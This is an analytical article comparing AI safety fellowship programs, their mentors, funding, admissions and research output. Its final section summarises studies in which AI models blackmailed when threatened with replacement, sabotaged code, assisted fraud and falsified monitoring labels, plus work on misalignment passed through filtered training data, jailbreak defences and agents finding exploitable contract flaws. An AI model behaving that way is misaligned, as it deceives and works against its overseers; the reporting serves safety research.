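Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the repost specifies who proposes the project. OpenAI called the research "independent" in the announcement's subtitle and told applicants further down that fellows would "work closely with OpenAI mentors". This wording would fit a program in which fellows bring their own questions and get advice on them, or one in which they choose from a mentor's list, as Anthropic's fellows do.

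#### The dispute over timing

OpenAI announced its safety fellowship on social media at 12:12 p.m. on April 6. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) that *The New Yorker* had published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz a few hours earlier. Farrow and Marantz reported that OpenAI had dissolved two teams that worked on the risks of very advanced AI and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its US tax filings. Farrow pointed out the timing on social media. OpenAI said the fellowship was meant to support independent research on safety and alignment and to "develop the next generation of talent".

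A gap of a few hours is weak evidence that OpenAI created the fellowship in response to the article. The company already had dates, a workspace and an application form, which suggests that it began planning well before that morning. It may still have chosen the day of the announcement with the article in mind, but the program's terms can't show whether it did.

The Next Web also raised the more important question of whether a fellowship can replace safety research inside the company. It described OpenAI as directing outsiders toward safety questions "at arm's length" instead of rebuilding its internal teams. According to its chronology, OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team, to which it had promised 20% of its compute, in May 2024. The AGI Readiness team ended that October, and the Mission Alignment team ended in February 2026.

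The fellowship's terms support part of this criticism. Fellows have no access to internal systems, so they can't inspect an unreleased model or object to how the company is training it, as an internal team could. But a company can pay for both kinds of research. The sixteen potential mentors came from safety and alignment teams that evidently still existed in the spring of 2026, though mentoring outsiders takes some of their time. To find out whether the fellowship substituted for internal research, one would need to compare the size and budget of those teams before and after it began.

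Jan Leike connects OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs. He co-led OpenAI's superalignment team until he left in May 2024, and Anthropic lists him first among the potential mentors for its 2026 safety fellows.

### Do senior people get to choose?

Anthropic started two programs for experienced people in late 2026, and in neither does it leave the choice of project to the participants. If mentors proposed projects only because beginners don't know which questions are worth asking, one would expect these programs to let participants bring their own.

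Participants in the Anthropic Residency will stay for six weeks, three months or six months and be paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, while a fellow's stipend is equivalent to about $200,000 a year. Anthropic argued that as AI models improve, researchers will matter more for setting an agenda and deciding "what is worth doing", which is close to a definition of research taste, and that senior people in quantitative fields are often good at this already. Yet residents will work on problems that Anthropic's researchers outline and match to each resident's background.

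This makes general inexperience a less convincing explanation for mentors' control over projects, though inexperience with AI remains a good one. A physics professor new to machine learning may know how to judge a research plan but not which experiments people have already tried. Anthropic says that residents need to understand frontier AI before they can apply their other skills, and it sets aside time for them to study. Alternatively, mentors may control projects because Anthropic wants its own questions answered, regardless of who does the work. The six-month placements could help distinguish these explanations. If Anthropic assigns problems in order to teach residents, they should be choosing their own by the fourth or fifth month.

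The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship is for philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, lawyers and policy experts who have a PhD, are completing one, or have similar experience. Anthropic offers fellows $100,000 to $167,000 for about four months, from January 12 to May 8, 2027. Each fellow gets "a concrete, scoped project" matched to their background. Applicants who reach the later stages will discuss their interests and possible project directions with potential mentors, so they may have some influence over the project before they accept.

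Much of this fellowship is about improving Anthropic's product, the AI model Claude. Fellows will test how well Claude reasons in their field and build training environments, which are sets of scored tasks that a model practices on. An economist might write problems with a known correct answer, and a philosopher might write hard cases in ethics. The advertisement lists AI safety as one of several subjects that call for expert judgment. Anthropic thus uses the word "fellowship" for rather different kinds of work, and someone who lists an Anthropic fellowship on a CV in 2027 may never have done safety research.

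Conceptual fellows get internal evaluation tools and most safety fellows don't, probably because the two programs are meant to produce different kinds of results. Safety fellows are expected to produce something public, usually a paper, which they can do with public models. Conceptual fellows produce tests and training tasks that the company can use on its own models, and they need its tools to do so. Residents will work with "frontier models", but Anthropic did not specify whether these include unreleased ones.

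The advertisement for the Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship doesn't mention later employment. Anthropic wants its residents to be able to continue in AI research full-time, "whether at Anthropic or elsewhere", and reminds them that most of its research jobs require a move to San Francisco.

### Google DeepMind's different rules

Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) compared the large companies and found that Google and Google DeepMind place students and fellows on research teams for several months. These programs cover many AI topics and aren't always labeled as alignment programs. In the same comparison, Microsoft and Meta fund outside work on responsible AI through academic partnerships, grants and residency-style programs.

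Google DeepMind does not direct the research of its postdoctoral fellows at British universities, so its rule on problem selection is the opposite of the one in Anthropic's programs. The Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genomics research center, repeated this condition when it announced one of the fellowships, for someone who will apply AI to genomics. The fellow will have a faculty supervisor at the institute and collaborators at a university, so a Google DeepMind mentor would be one of several advisers.

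Staff of the same company follow a different rule when they mentor safety researchers through MATS. David Lindner of Google DeepMind told applicants in his mentor profile (*David Lindner*) that he would propose concrete projects and that "you should not expect to work on your own research idea". His fellows could refine the listed projects, and they would work in teams of two or three and decide low-level details mostly by themselves.

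These two cases show that a developer can give newcomers very different amounts of freedom, since Google DeepMind employs the mentors in both. A postdoctoral fellow has a PhD, a university post and more time, so the company loses little by letting her work independently. Someone with twelve weeks may well be better off with a project that is already planned.

### Constellation's role

Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on Constellation to host their fellows in Berkeley. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describes Constellation as a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. It is also Anthropic's official recruiting partner and manages interviews for the company's 2026 safety program. OpenAI directed questions about applications to a Constellation address, which suggests that Constellation helped with its recruitment too, though OpenAI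 did not describe such a role.

Constellation also has its own fellowship, Astra, a five-month program at the same Berkeley center, with outside mentors and Constellation staff who help fellows manage their research and look for work. Former Astra fellows now work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at nonprofits and government institutes. Astra's stipend is $8,400 a month according to cleverhack, about half of what Anthropic pays.

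One organization therefore recruits for one developer, houses the fellows of two, and trains others who may later join either. This might partly explain why OpenAI's terms resemble Anthropic's so closely, although OpenAI could just as easily have copied Anthropic's public advertisement. Fellows who share a building can hear about work at a rival company or outside any company. This overlap could also make the field more uniform. If the same staff screen applicants for several programs and tend to overlook some kinds of candidates, those candidates may be turned down by all of them.

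Anthropic has not published how it and Constellation divide the decisions. Managing interviews might mean scheduling them or deciding who reaches the final round. In 2025, at least, an Anthropic team lead held the research discussion.

### The programs side by side

The table gives the terms that each developer has published. The row for OpenAI also draws on the application details that Scholars World reposted.

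| Program | Who proposes the project | Who pays the fellow | Model access | Workplace | Stated link to hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program, safety track (2026) | Mentors pitch; fellows choose and shape | Anthropic funds a stipend | Mostly open-weight models and public interfaces | Shared offices in Berkeley or London, or remote | Seeks people interested in a full-time job there; guarantees no offers |
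| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Not stated | OpenAI funds a stipend | Credits for public interfaces; no internal systems | Constellation in Berkeley, or remote | None stated; aims to develop new talent |
| Anthropic Residency | Anthropic researchers outline problems | Anthropic | "Frontier models", not specified further | Anthropic's San Francisco offices preferred | Aims for residents to continue there or elsewhere |
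| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | Scoped project matched to the fellow, after talks with possible mentors | Anthropic, through an outside employer | Frontier Claude models and internal evaluation tools | San Francisco by default | None stated |
| Google DeepMind postdoctoral fellowships | The fellow; the company does not direct research | The university, with Google DeepMind funding | Not stated | A university or research institute | None stated; aims at academic or other research leadership |

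Among these five programs, the company with the least say over the project is also the one whose fellows work outside its offices under outside supervisors. Five programs are far too few to show that one causes the other. In the table, closer access to a developer's models comes with projects that the developer defines.

### How much freedom fellows have in practice

Anthropic could use the words "choose and shape" to describe very different experiences. In one hypothetical cohort, 40 fellows choose from 80 proposals by mentors. Everyone gets their first choice, and ten fellows persuade their mentors to supervise the fellows' own ideas instead. In another, 40 fellows have only 40 proposals to choose from, so the last to be matched take what remains, and "shaping" means deciding which models to test.

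Mentors in MATS have shown such a range. Lindner warned fellows not to expect to pursue their own ideas, while Team Shard's mentors encouraged fellows to do so, even though both streams had a mentor from Google DeepMind. Anthropic's mentors may differ just as much. A fellow's freedom could depend mainly on which of fifteen or more mentors she works with, and a general description of the program would not show these differences.

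The documents also don't cover what happens when a project goes badly. A fellow might want to abandon her mentor's hypothesis in the second month, or publish a result that embarrasses the mentor's team. Her willingness to say so depends on the mentor's temperament and on what happened to the last fellow who raised a similar problem.

Records would settle much of this if they showed which proposals fellows saw, how they ranked them, which project each fellow got, and how the question in the final paper differed from the one in the proposal. Someone would also have to ask the fellow and the mentor separately who suggested each major change. Anthropic's program staff collect the proposals and do the matching, so they probably already have most of these records.

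## What accounts and admissions data show about developer staff in independent programs

When a developer's staff mentor in an independent program, the developer does not pay the fellows or run admissions. MATS is the best place to see how much influence developers still have, because it publishes its donations and has explained how it chooses mentors. Developers give MATS almost no money, but their employees make up at least an eighth of its mentors, and some of them also advise it on who else should mentor.

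### How MATS chooses mentors

MATS has more prospective mentors than it can use. After its winter 2023–24 cohort, it planned an advisory board to help choose among them. MATS described the resulting selection process for the following winter as a "chain of trust", in which its staff choose advisers, the advisers choose mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their projects. MATS staff oversee each step.

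That winter, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to admit 80. Twelve advisers scored the mentor applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in fields they knew, and a typical applicant got scores from four of them. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some people between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected that its advisers shared biases. It made an exception to its timetable for one late applicant who was very prominent in the field.

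The advisers came from nonprofits, think tanks, grantmakers and developers' safety teams. Ten of the twelve later let MATS publish their names. They include Ethan Perez, who leads a team at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, both of whom are MATS mentors. Before MATS released the names, one reader objected that outsiders could not check the chain of trust from totals by field and type of employer. MATS answered that advisers gave more honest ratings when anonymous because they did not have to fear reprisals.

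The table shows how each type of research fared that winter.

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |

Control research looks for ways to prevent disasters even if a model is trying to cause one. The agency track covers how goal-directed systems behave and cooperate, so Lena could have taken her question about bargaining there. She could have applied to six mentors there, and MATS had turned away nine others.

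The panel's makeup doesn't explain why interpretability researchers did so badly. Six of the twelve advisers worked on interpretability, as many as worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The advisers may have thought the field was crowded, since it had the most applicants. Once accepted, interpretability mentors averaged slightly more fellows than control mentors, 2.6 against 2.2. Control research isn't a specialty of developers, either. Another adviser was Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that did much to start that field.

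The panel has since grown. In a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd put its size at 20 to 40 people. In September, MATS advertised for someone to run the whole mentor selection process (*(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection*, 2026). MATS compared the job to grantmaking, and its leadership keeps final approval.

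According to the same advertisement, MATS judges returning mentors partly by their past fellows' outcomes, including their careers. This could unintentionally favor mentors who work at AI developers. If Anthropic is hiring and its mentors' fellows get jobs there, those mentors have a better record and may get more fellows next time. A mentor at a three-person nonprofit with no vacancies can't improve her record that way, even if she teaches well.

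### What share of the mentors work for developers

For summer 2026, MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Here, a mentor counts as developer staff only if they currently work at a company that trains frontier models, and each person is counted once.

MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* lists 13 mentors. Despite the name, all of them work at Anthropic, though two used to work at OpenAI. Eleven of them are also in the later version, which MATS calls the Anthropic stream. Counting only those 11, plus Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, who each had a stream that summer, gives 13 of about 100 mentors. Including three more Google DeepMind mentors whom Kidd named in January would raise the count to 16.

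The 16% figure is a minimum, because the count leaves out any other mentors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta. The megastream listed 13 mentors, but dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organizations pitched projects at its opening session. A fellow who got a Redwood project therefore had a main mentor from a nonprofit but met that mentor at an event Anthropic organized.

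Developer staff could supervise a much larger share of fellows than their share of mentors suggests. The program averaged only 1.2 fellows per mentor that summer, but some mentors take several. If each of the 13 developer staff took three, they would supervise 39 of the 120 fellows, or about a third. Nanda alone had worked with about 60 fellows by 2026. MATS had 446 alumni by that January, although the two figures may not count exactly the same people.

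### Who pays

MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists the donations it has received since it became an independent charity. Cash donations for 2025 total $20,891,404, none of it from developers. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money, gave $20,011,710, or 96%.

In 2024, Coefficient Giving supplied about 65% of MATS's roughly $6.2 million in funding. Another $1.5 million came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had managed MATS's money before MATS became independent. MATS came to depend more on one source of funding as it grew.

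Developers donated credits and subscriptions. Anthropic gave credits worth about $35,000 in late 2024, Google gave about $100,000 worth in November 2025, and OpenAI gave access to ChatGPT Pro and its coding tool Codex, worth about $120,000, in March 2026. Thinking Machines, another AI company, gave research grants with no stated value. The three gifts with stated values total $255,000 over about a year and a half, equal to 1.2% of the cash MATS received in 2025 alone.

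These gifts are small compared with the cost of one cohort's experiments. For winter 2027, MATS offers fellows on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for compute, or about $44,000 over twelve weeks, so OpenAI's gift would cover fewer than three fellows' budgets. MATS had offered $8,000 a month for autumn 2026, and its compute budget is now comparable to Anthropic's $15,000. Fellows who choose the independent program still receive a smaller stipend. MATS pays $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, while Anthropic pays the equivalent of about $16,700 a month.

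#### Donors with stakes in developers

Some of the people behind MATS's donors have invested in a developer. When Anthropic announced its $124 million funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Good Ventures, as another participant. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave MATS $289,000 in 2025. Either man may want Anthropic to do well, or may have invested for the same reason he gives to safety research. The donation list doesn't show which motive applies, and it contains no sign that either man asked MATS to favor Anthropic's mentors.

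Coefficient Giving funds MATS and has staff among its mentors. MATS lists three for autumn 2026, at least two of whom specialize in biological risks. Grantmakers also sat on the panel that rated mentors in 2024. If any outside organization could shape MATS as a whole, it is Coefficient Giving rather than a developer.

#### What mentors' time is worth

Developers mostly contribute time. Kidd guessed that mid-level staff on their safety teams earn over $1 million a year, or about $500 an hour. If 13 mentors each spend three hours a week on fellows for twelve weeks, that comes to 468 hours, or $234,000. One cohort's mentoring would be worth nearly as much as all the credits since 2024.

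MATS could probably replace most of these mentors, since it accepted only 27% of the people who applied to mentor in winter 2026. But its panel had rated the replacements lower, and they couldn't write references as colleagues of Anthropic's hiring managers. Losing Coefficient Giving's funding would be a far bigger problem for MATS than losing these mentors.

### How MATS chooses fellows

Mentors used to have nearly complete control over whom they supervised. In 2025, MATS told applicants that the mentor they chose would review their application independently. For winter 2026, MATS warned that the process varied by stream and that some streams might ask for interviews or a coding test.

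MATS then centralized the first stages, and by autumn 2026 it was screening applicants itself before each stream ran its own tests and final interviews. For winter 2027, applicants to the experimental track take one or two standard assessments of "research taste and technical implementation skills", and those who pass rank the streams they want.

The change makes it somewhat harder for mentors to fill a stream with people who already agree with them, because someone else narrows the pool first. It also shifts some power to whoever writes the taste test, since applicants must do well on it before any mentor sees them. If MATS repeated the test at the end of the program, for fellows and for applicants who narrowly missed a place, it could also measure how much the program steers its fellows.

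#### What mentors ask for

Kidd called selection "something like a service to mentors". Some mentors design their own tests. Nanda, for example, has applicants spend about ten hours investigating something of their choice inside a model and present their findings.

Mentors at AI developers value speed highly. Mentors in the Anthropic stream want "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly". Conmy told applicants that fast execution was highly important, and that he found it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute fast from scratch. By contrast, a mentor in agent foundations, a theoretical area, judged fit by philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. Kidd said selection gave little weight to broad knowledge of the field, mostly because mentors don't necessarily want it, and thought this might be a weakness.

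A mentor who, like Conmy, chooses people for execution because he can supply the direction himself will tend to get fellows with weaker opinions about what to study. If they agree with him at the end, selection is less likely to be the explanation. This division of labor may still be sensible for twelve weeks, but the fellow spends them practicing a skill she already had.

#### An unsigned analysis of the applications

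*MATS fellow selection* (2026) is an analysis dated May 10 that apparently draws on MATS's own application records. It names no author or publisher, so its figures can only be suggestive. By its account, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, the first cohort with central review. An AI model scored their materials against set criteria, about 600 applicants went on to the streams, and about 120 got offers. If these figures are right, mentors still chose about one in five of the applicants who reached them.

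Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in. In a random pair of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted one had the higher score 70 to 78% of the time. Among fellows, however, the scores barely correlated with mentors' later ratings in any of three cohorts.

Coding ability may still be useful despite this result, because only admitted fellows have ratings. If most of them did well on the test, the remaining differences between them would be small, and someone who got in with a poor score probably had another strength that made up for it. Similarly, height may predict little about who plays best within a professional basketball team, even though it matters in basketball.

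References from AI safety organizations predicted selection better than any other type of reference, but they were weaker predictors of later performance. In *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, from the same unsigned series, mentors gave the 32 fellows with such a reference an average score of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the 54 without one. The reference added no predictive value once the analysis accounted for the central reviewers' scores. If the pattern is real, newcomers with no contacts in the field face a disadvantage in admission that their later work wouldn't justify.

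Applications generally predicted ratings poorly. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, another part of the series, reports that application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts. It summarizes this as under 25%, which is true of only one cohort. Each cohort had fewer than 70 usable records, so the differences between cohorts could be noise.

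Mentors rated fellows separately on skill in their field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission, but the four scores were so closely correlated that they mostly measured a single overall impression. That impression could partly reflect a mentor's liking for a fellow who shares her views, so high ratings can't show that a fellow learned to judge research well.

### The argument over execution and understanding

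Commenters on *AI safety undervalues founders* debated whether mentors should choose people for their ability to execute at all. The post argues that the field gives researchers too much status compared with people who start organizations. Its writer, who helped MATS grow, declared a conflict of interest. The main critic, who hires for the nonprofit Lightcone, turned the discussion to the quality of MATS fellows.

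The critic thought the typical fellow had become less impressive over the last few cohorts. The critic wrote that half the fellows could not explain at the end of the program why AI might threaten human survival, and that they lost interest when someone tried to discuss strategy. In the critic's view, recent fellows might be better engineers than the early ones but would contribute less to the field.

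The author called the claim about half the fellows incorrect and pointed to tougher admissions. MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. Mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had also risen. The author suggested that the critic had noticed a shift from theoretical to experimental research.

The critic replied that a falling acceptance rate proves little, because as a program becomes a route to very well-paid jobs, more people apply to get those jobs and learn to look like good candidates. The critic added that mentors' ratings might be rising only because more mentors wanted pure engineering skill. The author largely agreed about the ratings. A growing number of mentors did care mainly about execution, and the author considered this "a feature, not a bug", partly because researchers can learn strategy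 and taste on the job.

By then they agreed on more than the tone suggested. The critic also thought people can often learn taste on the job, but feared recruiting people who didn't already care about the danger. The critic attributed the trend to large organizations with many vacancies, which need people to carry out research and so put pressure on any program that serves as their hiring pipeline to supply them.

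Neither side had good data. The critic relied on impressions from conversations, and the author had no charts prepared. In the unsigned analysis, average ratings were between 7.2 and 7.5 in each of the four cohorts before summer 2026, with no clear rise or fall. However, mentors may grade each cohort against what they have come to expect, which would keep the average flat even if quality changed. A person who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had probably slipped a little, but also remembered more very weak fellows in the fourth. Some of the later fellows this person met had apparently never thought about the danger, though most were very concerned.

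If the critic is right, steering becomes more likely, because a fellow who arrives with strong technical skills but no opinion about which risks matter will probably get her first opinion from her mentor. The early fellows had often read about the subject for years, so they had more grounds for disagreeing with their mentors.

Two other people in the thread described pressure on the choice of project. One MATS mentor wrote that fellows' careers benefit most from results that outsiders can recognize, even when a mentor would rather they spent the time thinking. For the latest cohort, this mentor had picked people who seemed happy to spend three months thinking. An applicant with no coding skills had looked for a stream like that and found that most mentors wanted to test very specific hypotheses. The mentor's comment supports the idea that job prospects push fellows toward quick, visible work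 regardless of who employs the mentor.

### Conflicts of interest and the portfolio

MATS publishes a conflict-of-interest policy alongside its bylaws. Charities usually write such policies to stop directors and staff from profiting from the charity's decisions. When MATS chooses mentors, it also has advisers flag their conflicts and disregards conflicted ratings, such as an adviser's rating of himself.

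This rule deals with favors and self-dealing, but it does much less about advisers who score applicants highly because they sincerely agree with them. An adviser from Anthropic may believe that experiments on current models are the best route to safety and rate applicants accordingly. If she gives a high score to a stranger at a university who thinks the same, she has no conflict to declare. Requiring advisers to declare every shared opinion would be absurd, so the only real remedy is to have advisers who disagree with one another.

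MATS chose its advisers to cover different parts of the field, and Kidd compared the program to an index fund that invests in many approaches without betting heavily on one. At the time, the program was 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control, 12% agency, 10% governance and 9% security. Kidd said governance's share had stayed about the same for two years because the panel rated governance researchers relatively low and other programs specialized in governance.

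Supporting a range of research agendas keeps any one company's agenda from filling MATS and protects the field if an approach fails. But MATS's selection reflects the judgment of a few dozen established people. If developers employ many of the most respected researchers, developers' interests will weigh heavily in the portfolio even if it looks broad. MATS partly counteracts this by accepting some lower-rated mentors for variety, but it has not published how many, so the size of the effect is unclear.

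Offering many streams also does little to diversify the mentorship an individual fellow receives. MATS has dozens of streams, but each fellow joins only one. Seminars and conversations with other fellows expose her to other agendas, but her weekly meetings, paper and reference all come from her own stream.

### Mentors outside the developers

Mentors who don't work for AI developers also control projects, to varying degrees. In MATS's summer 2026 cohort, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks set the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that does mathematical work on neural networks, chose each project in discussion with the fellow, based on its research goals and the fellow's preferences. A stream on AI control offered several proposals but let fellows pitch their own. The mentor of an agent foundations stream aimed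 to agree on a topic with each fellow by the second week.

This range overlaps with the one among developer mentors, some of whom assign projects while others invite fellows' ideas. A mentor's control over the project is therefore not by itself a sign of a developer's influence. The problems developer mentors propose and the possibility of a job afterward may be specific to developers.

Other independent programs vary in how much they depend on developers. Pivotal and Astra both bring in outside mentors, and some of Pivotal's come from Google DeepMind. SPAR accepted about 300 people in one round, roughly three times as many as MATS. They can take part remotely and part-time but get no stipend. A participant who keeps her job or university place depends less on her mentor's opinion. Kidd recommended SPAR, Pivotal and LASR Labs, a London program, to people who want to strengthen an application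 to MATS, so some fellows will have worked under several mentors before they meet one from a developer.

GovAI, an AI policy research organization, runs seasonal fellowships in which each fellow carries out a governance project under an expert. *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (GovAI, 2026) reports that some fellows moved into entirely new subjects while others extended their previous work. The second group must have brought at least part of their research questions with them. Policy research needs little compute and no special access to models, so these fellows can continue the same work at a university, a think tank or a government office.

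## What fellows work on

Programs advertise their projects and fellows publish papers, so anyone can compare fellows' topics with their mentors' existing research. At Anthropic the two overlap heavily. The independent programs offer a wider range of topics, and in at least one of them a common theme comes largely from a nonprofit.

### Counting projects by theme

In December 2026, Garg counted the projects publicly listed by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, having read many project descriptions during months of mostly unsuccessful applications for AI safety jobs. Garg treats each project as a senior researcher's bet, and the collection as a picture of where the field is "betting on training the next line of researchers". The findings begin with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behavior by the calculations inside it.

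SPAR offered 137 projects for spring 2026 and assigned its own theme labels, sometimes several to a project. Among the first 53 on the list, 12 were labeled international governance, 11 alignment, 10 AI security, 7 AI control and 6 mechanistic interpretability. Only one of the 53 had a mentor who worked for an AI developer. That mentor, Rishub Jain of Google DeepMind, wanted help combining human and AI judgment to identify harmful conversations.

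Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, proposed 5 of the 12 projects on international governance. One of the five was about how inspectors could monitor chip production if governments agreed to halt AI development. So a mentor's employer can shape a program's topics even if it does not develop AI, and two mentors who propose many projects can make a theme look popular.

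Interpretability made up about 11% of the SPAR projects in this part of the list, compared with about a quarter of MATS in early 2026. Pivotal's mentors covered a wide range of topics in one round, according to *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*. One Google DeepMind researcher offered a project on whether models' explanations are faithful, and other mentors offered work on legal tests for AI, the geopolitics of superintelligence, and mechanistic interpretability. Lewis Hammond offered work on cooperative AI, so Lena could have taken her bargaining question to him.

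#### What a count leaves out

MATS mostly lists streams, in which a mentor may take five fellows, while SPAR lists single projects that may take one, so adding the two lists together mixes different units. Team sizes vary even more at AI Safety Camp. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* lists 23 people on one interpretability project, about models that process numerical data over time, which would count the same as a one-person project in a count of projects.

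The totals also depend on how projects are labeled. One SPAR project would train a model to provoke strange behavior in a second model, using the second model's internal activity as the reward. SPAR labeled it only "alignment", though someone else might call it interpretability. Another project, on making a model's arithmetic reproducible so that inspectors can verify it, is labeled "developmental interpretability". A second person could label the same lists without seeing Garg's themes, and the rate of agreement would show how much the totals depend on one reader's judgment.

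Garg's count covers four programs, all independent, so it excludes the proposals that Anthropic's mentors pitch to their own fellows. Public lists also show only what mentors offered before fellows arrived. A fellow in an interpretability stream might write a paper on something else, and the lists don't distinguish a project that attracted no suitable applicants from one that attracted fifty.

Developers can also influence what fellows work on without mentoring them. One SPAR project, under mentors at the University of California, Berkeley, aimed to detect the harmful behaviors that Anthropic had described in its research on agentic misalignment. Another, at the Center on Long-Term Risk, would look for drawbacks in a training technique that Anthropic uses in production. Both projects started from Anthropic's publications, though the second could end up criticizing the company's methods. Counting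 mentors by employer would not measure this kind of influence.

### What Anthropic's fellows have published

More than 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship, according to Anthropic. The others may still be writing, or their projects may have failed. A list of papers therefore overrepresents topics that reliably produce a result in a few months.

When Anthropic launched the program, it listed 18 examples of earlier research under its research areas, on subjects such as supervising models more capable than their supervisors, resisting attacks, hidden misbehavior, interpretability and the possible welfare of AI systems. Comparing fellows' questions with these examples can show whether the questions were already on the company's agenda. Ten of the 18 came from earlier collaborations between the program's mentors and outside researchers, so people in much the same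 position as the first fellows had already helped shape that agenda.

#### Blackmail in a simulated company

In the agentic misalignment study, which produced the blackmail finding, the 16 models could send emails and read sensitive information. The fellows gave the models a reason to misbehave, such as a plan to replace them or a conflict with their goals.

The launch list already included several similar experiments, such as one on models with hidden harmful behavior that survives safety training. The fellows' study extended this work to models that act on their own in an office. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* continued it in July 2026 with four more case studies, in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers.

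The blackmail study also had a purpose outside science. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that its point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison 2026). The fellows may have had other reasons, and one employee doesn't speak for the whole team. But a newcomer may learn from such work to judge projects partly by whether they will make officials pay attention, which she might not learn at a university.

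Some researchers doubt that such experiments show as much as people think. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a group who compared research on scheming AI to the flawed studies of ape language 50 years ago. They agreed that the danger deserves study, but worried that a small community with shared beliefs would "over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours". If they are right, fellows could learn weak standards of evidence even from sincere, well-informed mentors.

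#### Owls in the numbers

Alex Cloud and Minh Le led the project on subliminal learning, and Anthropic lists Samuel Marks and Owain Evans among their mentors. The fellows had a "teacher" model with a strong preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. When they trained a "student" model on those numbers, it developed a preference for owls too. Misaligned behavior spread in the same way, even after they rigorously filtered the data.

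The effect appeared only when teacher and student had started as the same base model. This suggests that the numbers contained traces of the teacher's particular parameters, which could affect only a student built the same way, rather than a message about owls that any reader could decode. The result matters to developers because they often train models on text that other models wrote, and filtering out everything visibly harmful might not be enough.

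The project studied how traits pass between models through unrelated data. This fits Anthropic's broad interest in how misalignment arises, but none of the 18 examples at launch was about it. Among these papers, the project is the best evidence that fellows and mentors pursued a question the company had not already planned to study, though it doesn't establish whether a fellow or a mentor had the idea.

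#### Tools for looking inside models

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski worked on open-source circuit tracing under Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team. Their tool draws the steps it can trace inside a model as a diagram called an attribution graph. A user can change the strength of one internal feature and see whether the output changes as expected from the graph. One of the two interpretability examples on the launch list was work that broke a model's activity into understandable parts. The fellows extended this work and let people outside the company use it.

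A later project followed a mentor's tool even more closely. In 2026, Lindsey's team introduced the J-lens, a method for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. It uses Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens takes a plain average of the Jacobians from many positions in a text:

(J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

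Some positions give very noisy values, which spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version from a fellows project that Kola Ayonrinde led. It sorts the model's activity at each layer into clusters, fits one Jacobian C to each cluster, and combines them with learned weights w:

w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₖCₖ

In practice, the weights mostly remove clusters that give poor readings. In the tests, the new version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. J-lens users can also switch to it directly, because it is still a single linear calculation at each layer.

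Here the question clearly came from the mentor's agenda, since the tool didn't exist until the mentor's team built it. It was probably also a good question for a beginner, because there was a known weakness to fix, an existing method to beat and tests that would show within weeks whether an idea worked. These features make a problem suitable for a four-month project, and they are much more common in problems a mentor's team has already started on.

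Fellows also produced Petri, a tool for studying how models behave over long, simulated interactions. Petri is similar to the launch list's tests for sabotage and hidden misbehavior, and it lets other people run such tests themselves. One SPAR project in spring 2026 listed Petri among the tools it might use to study whether a model can predict its own behavior in a test when it sees the test's source code.

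#### Work that the company used, and work that embarrassed it

One fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The method uses only a handful of example attacks to block whole classes of similar ones. Anthropic calls this work a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it applies to models that could help someone cause a catastrophe. A fellow's project can thus help protect a commercial product, which gives the company a reason to want more like it.

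Other fellows built the attacks. Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, mentored by Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng, had AI agents search blockchain contracts for flaws that a thief could exploit. The agents found vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million and, separately, two that nobody had known about. The results gave defenders a warning and also showed that automated theft of this kind could be profitable.

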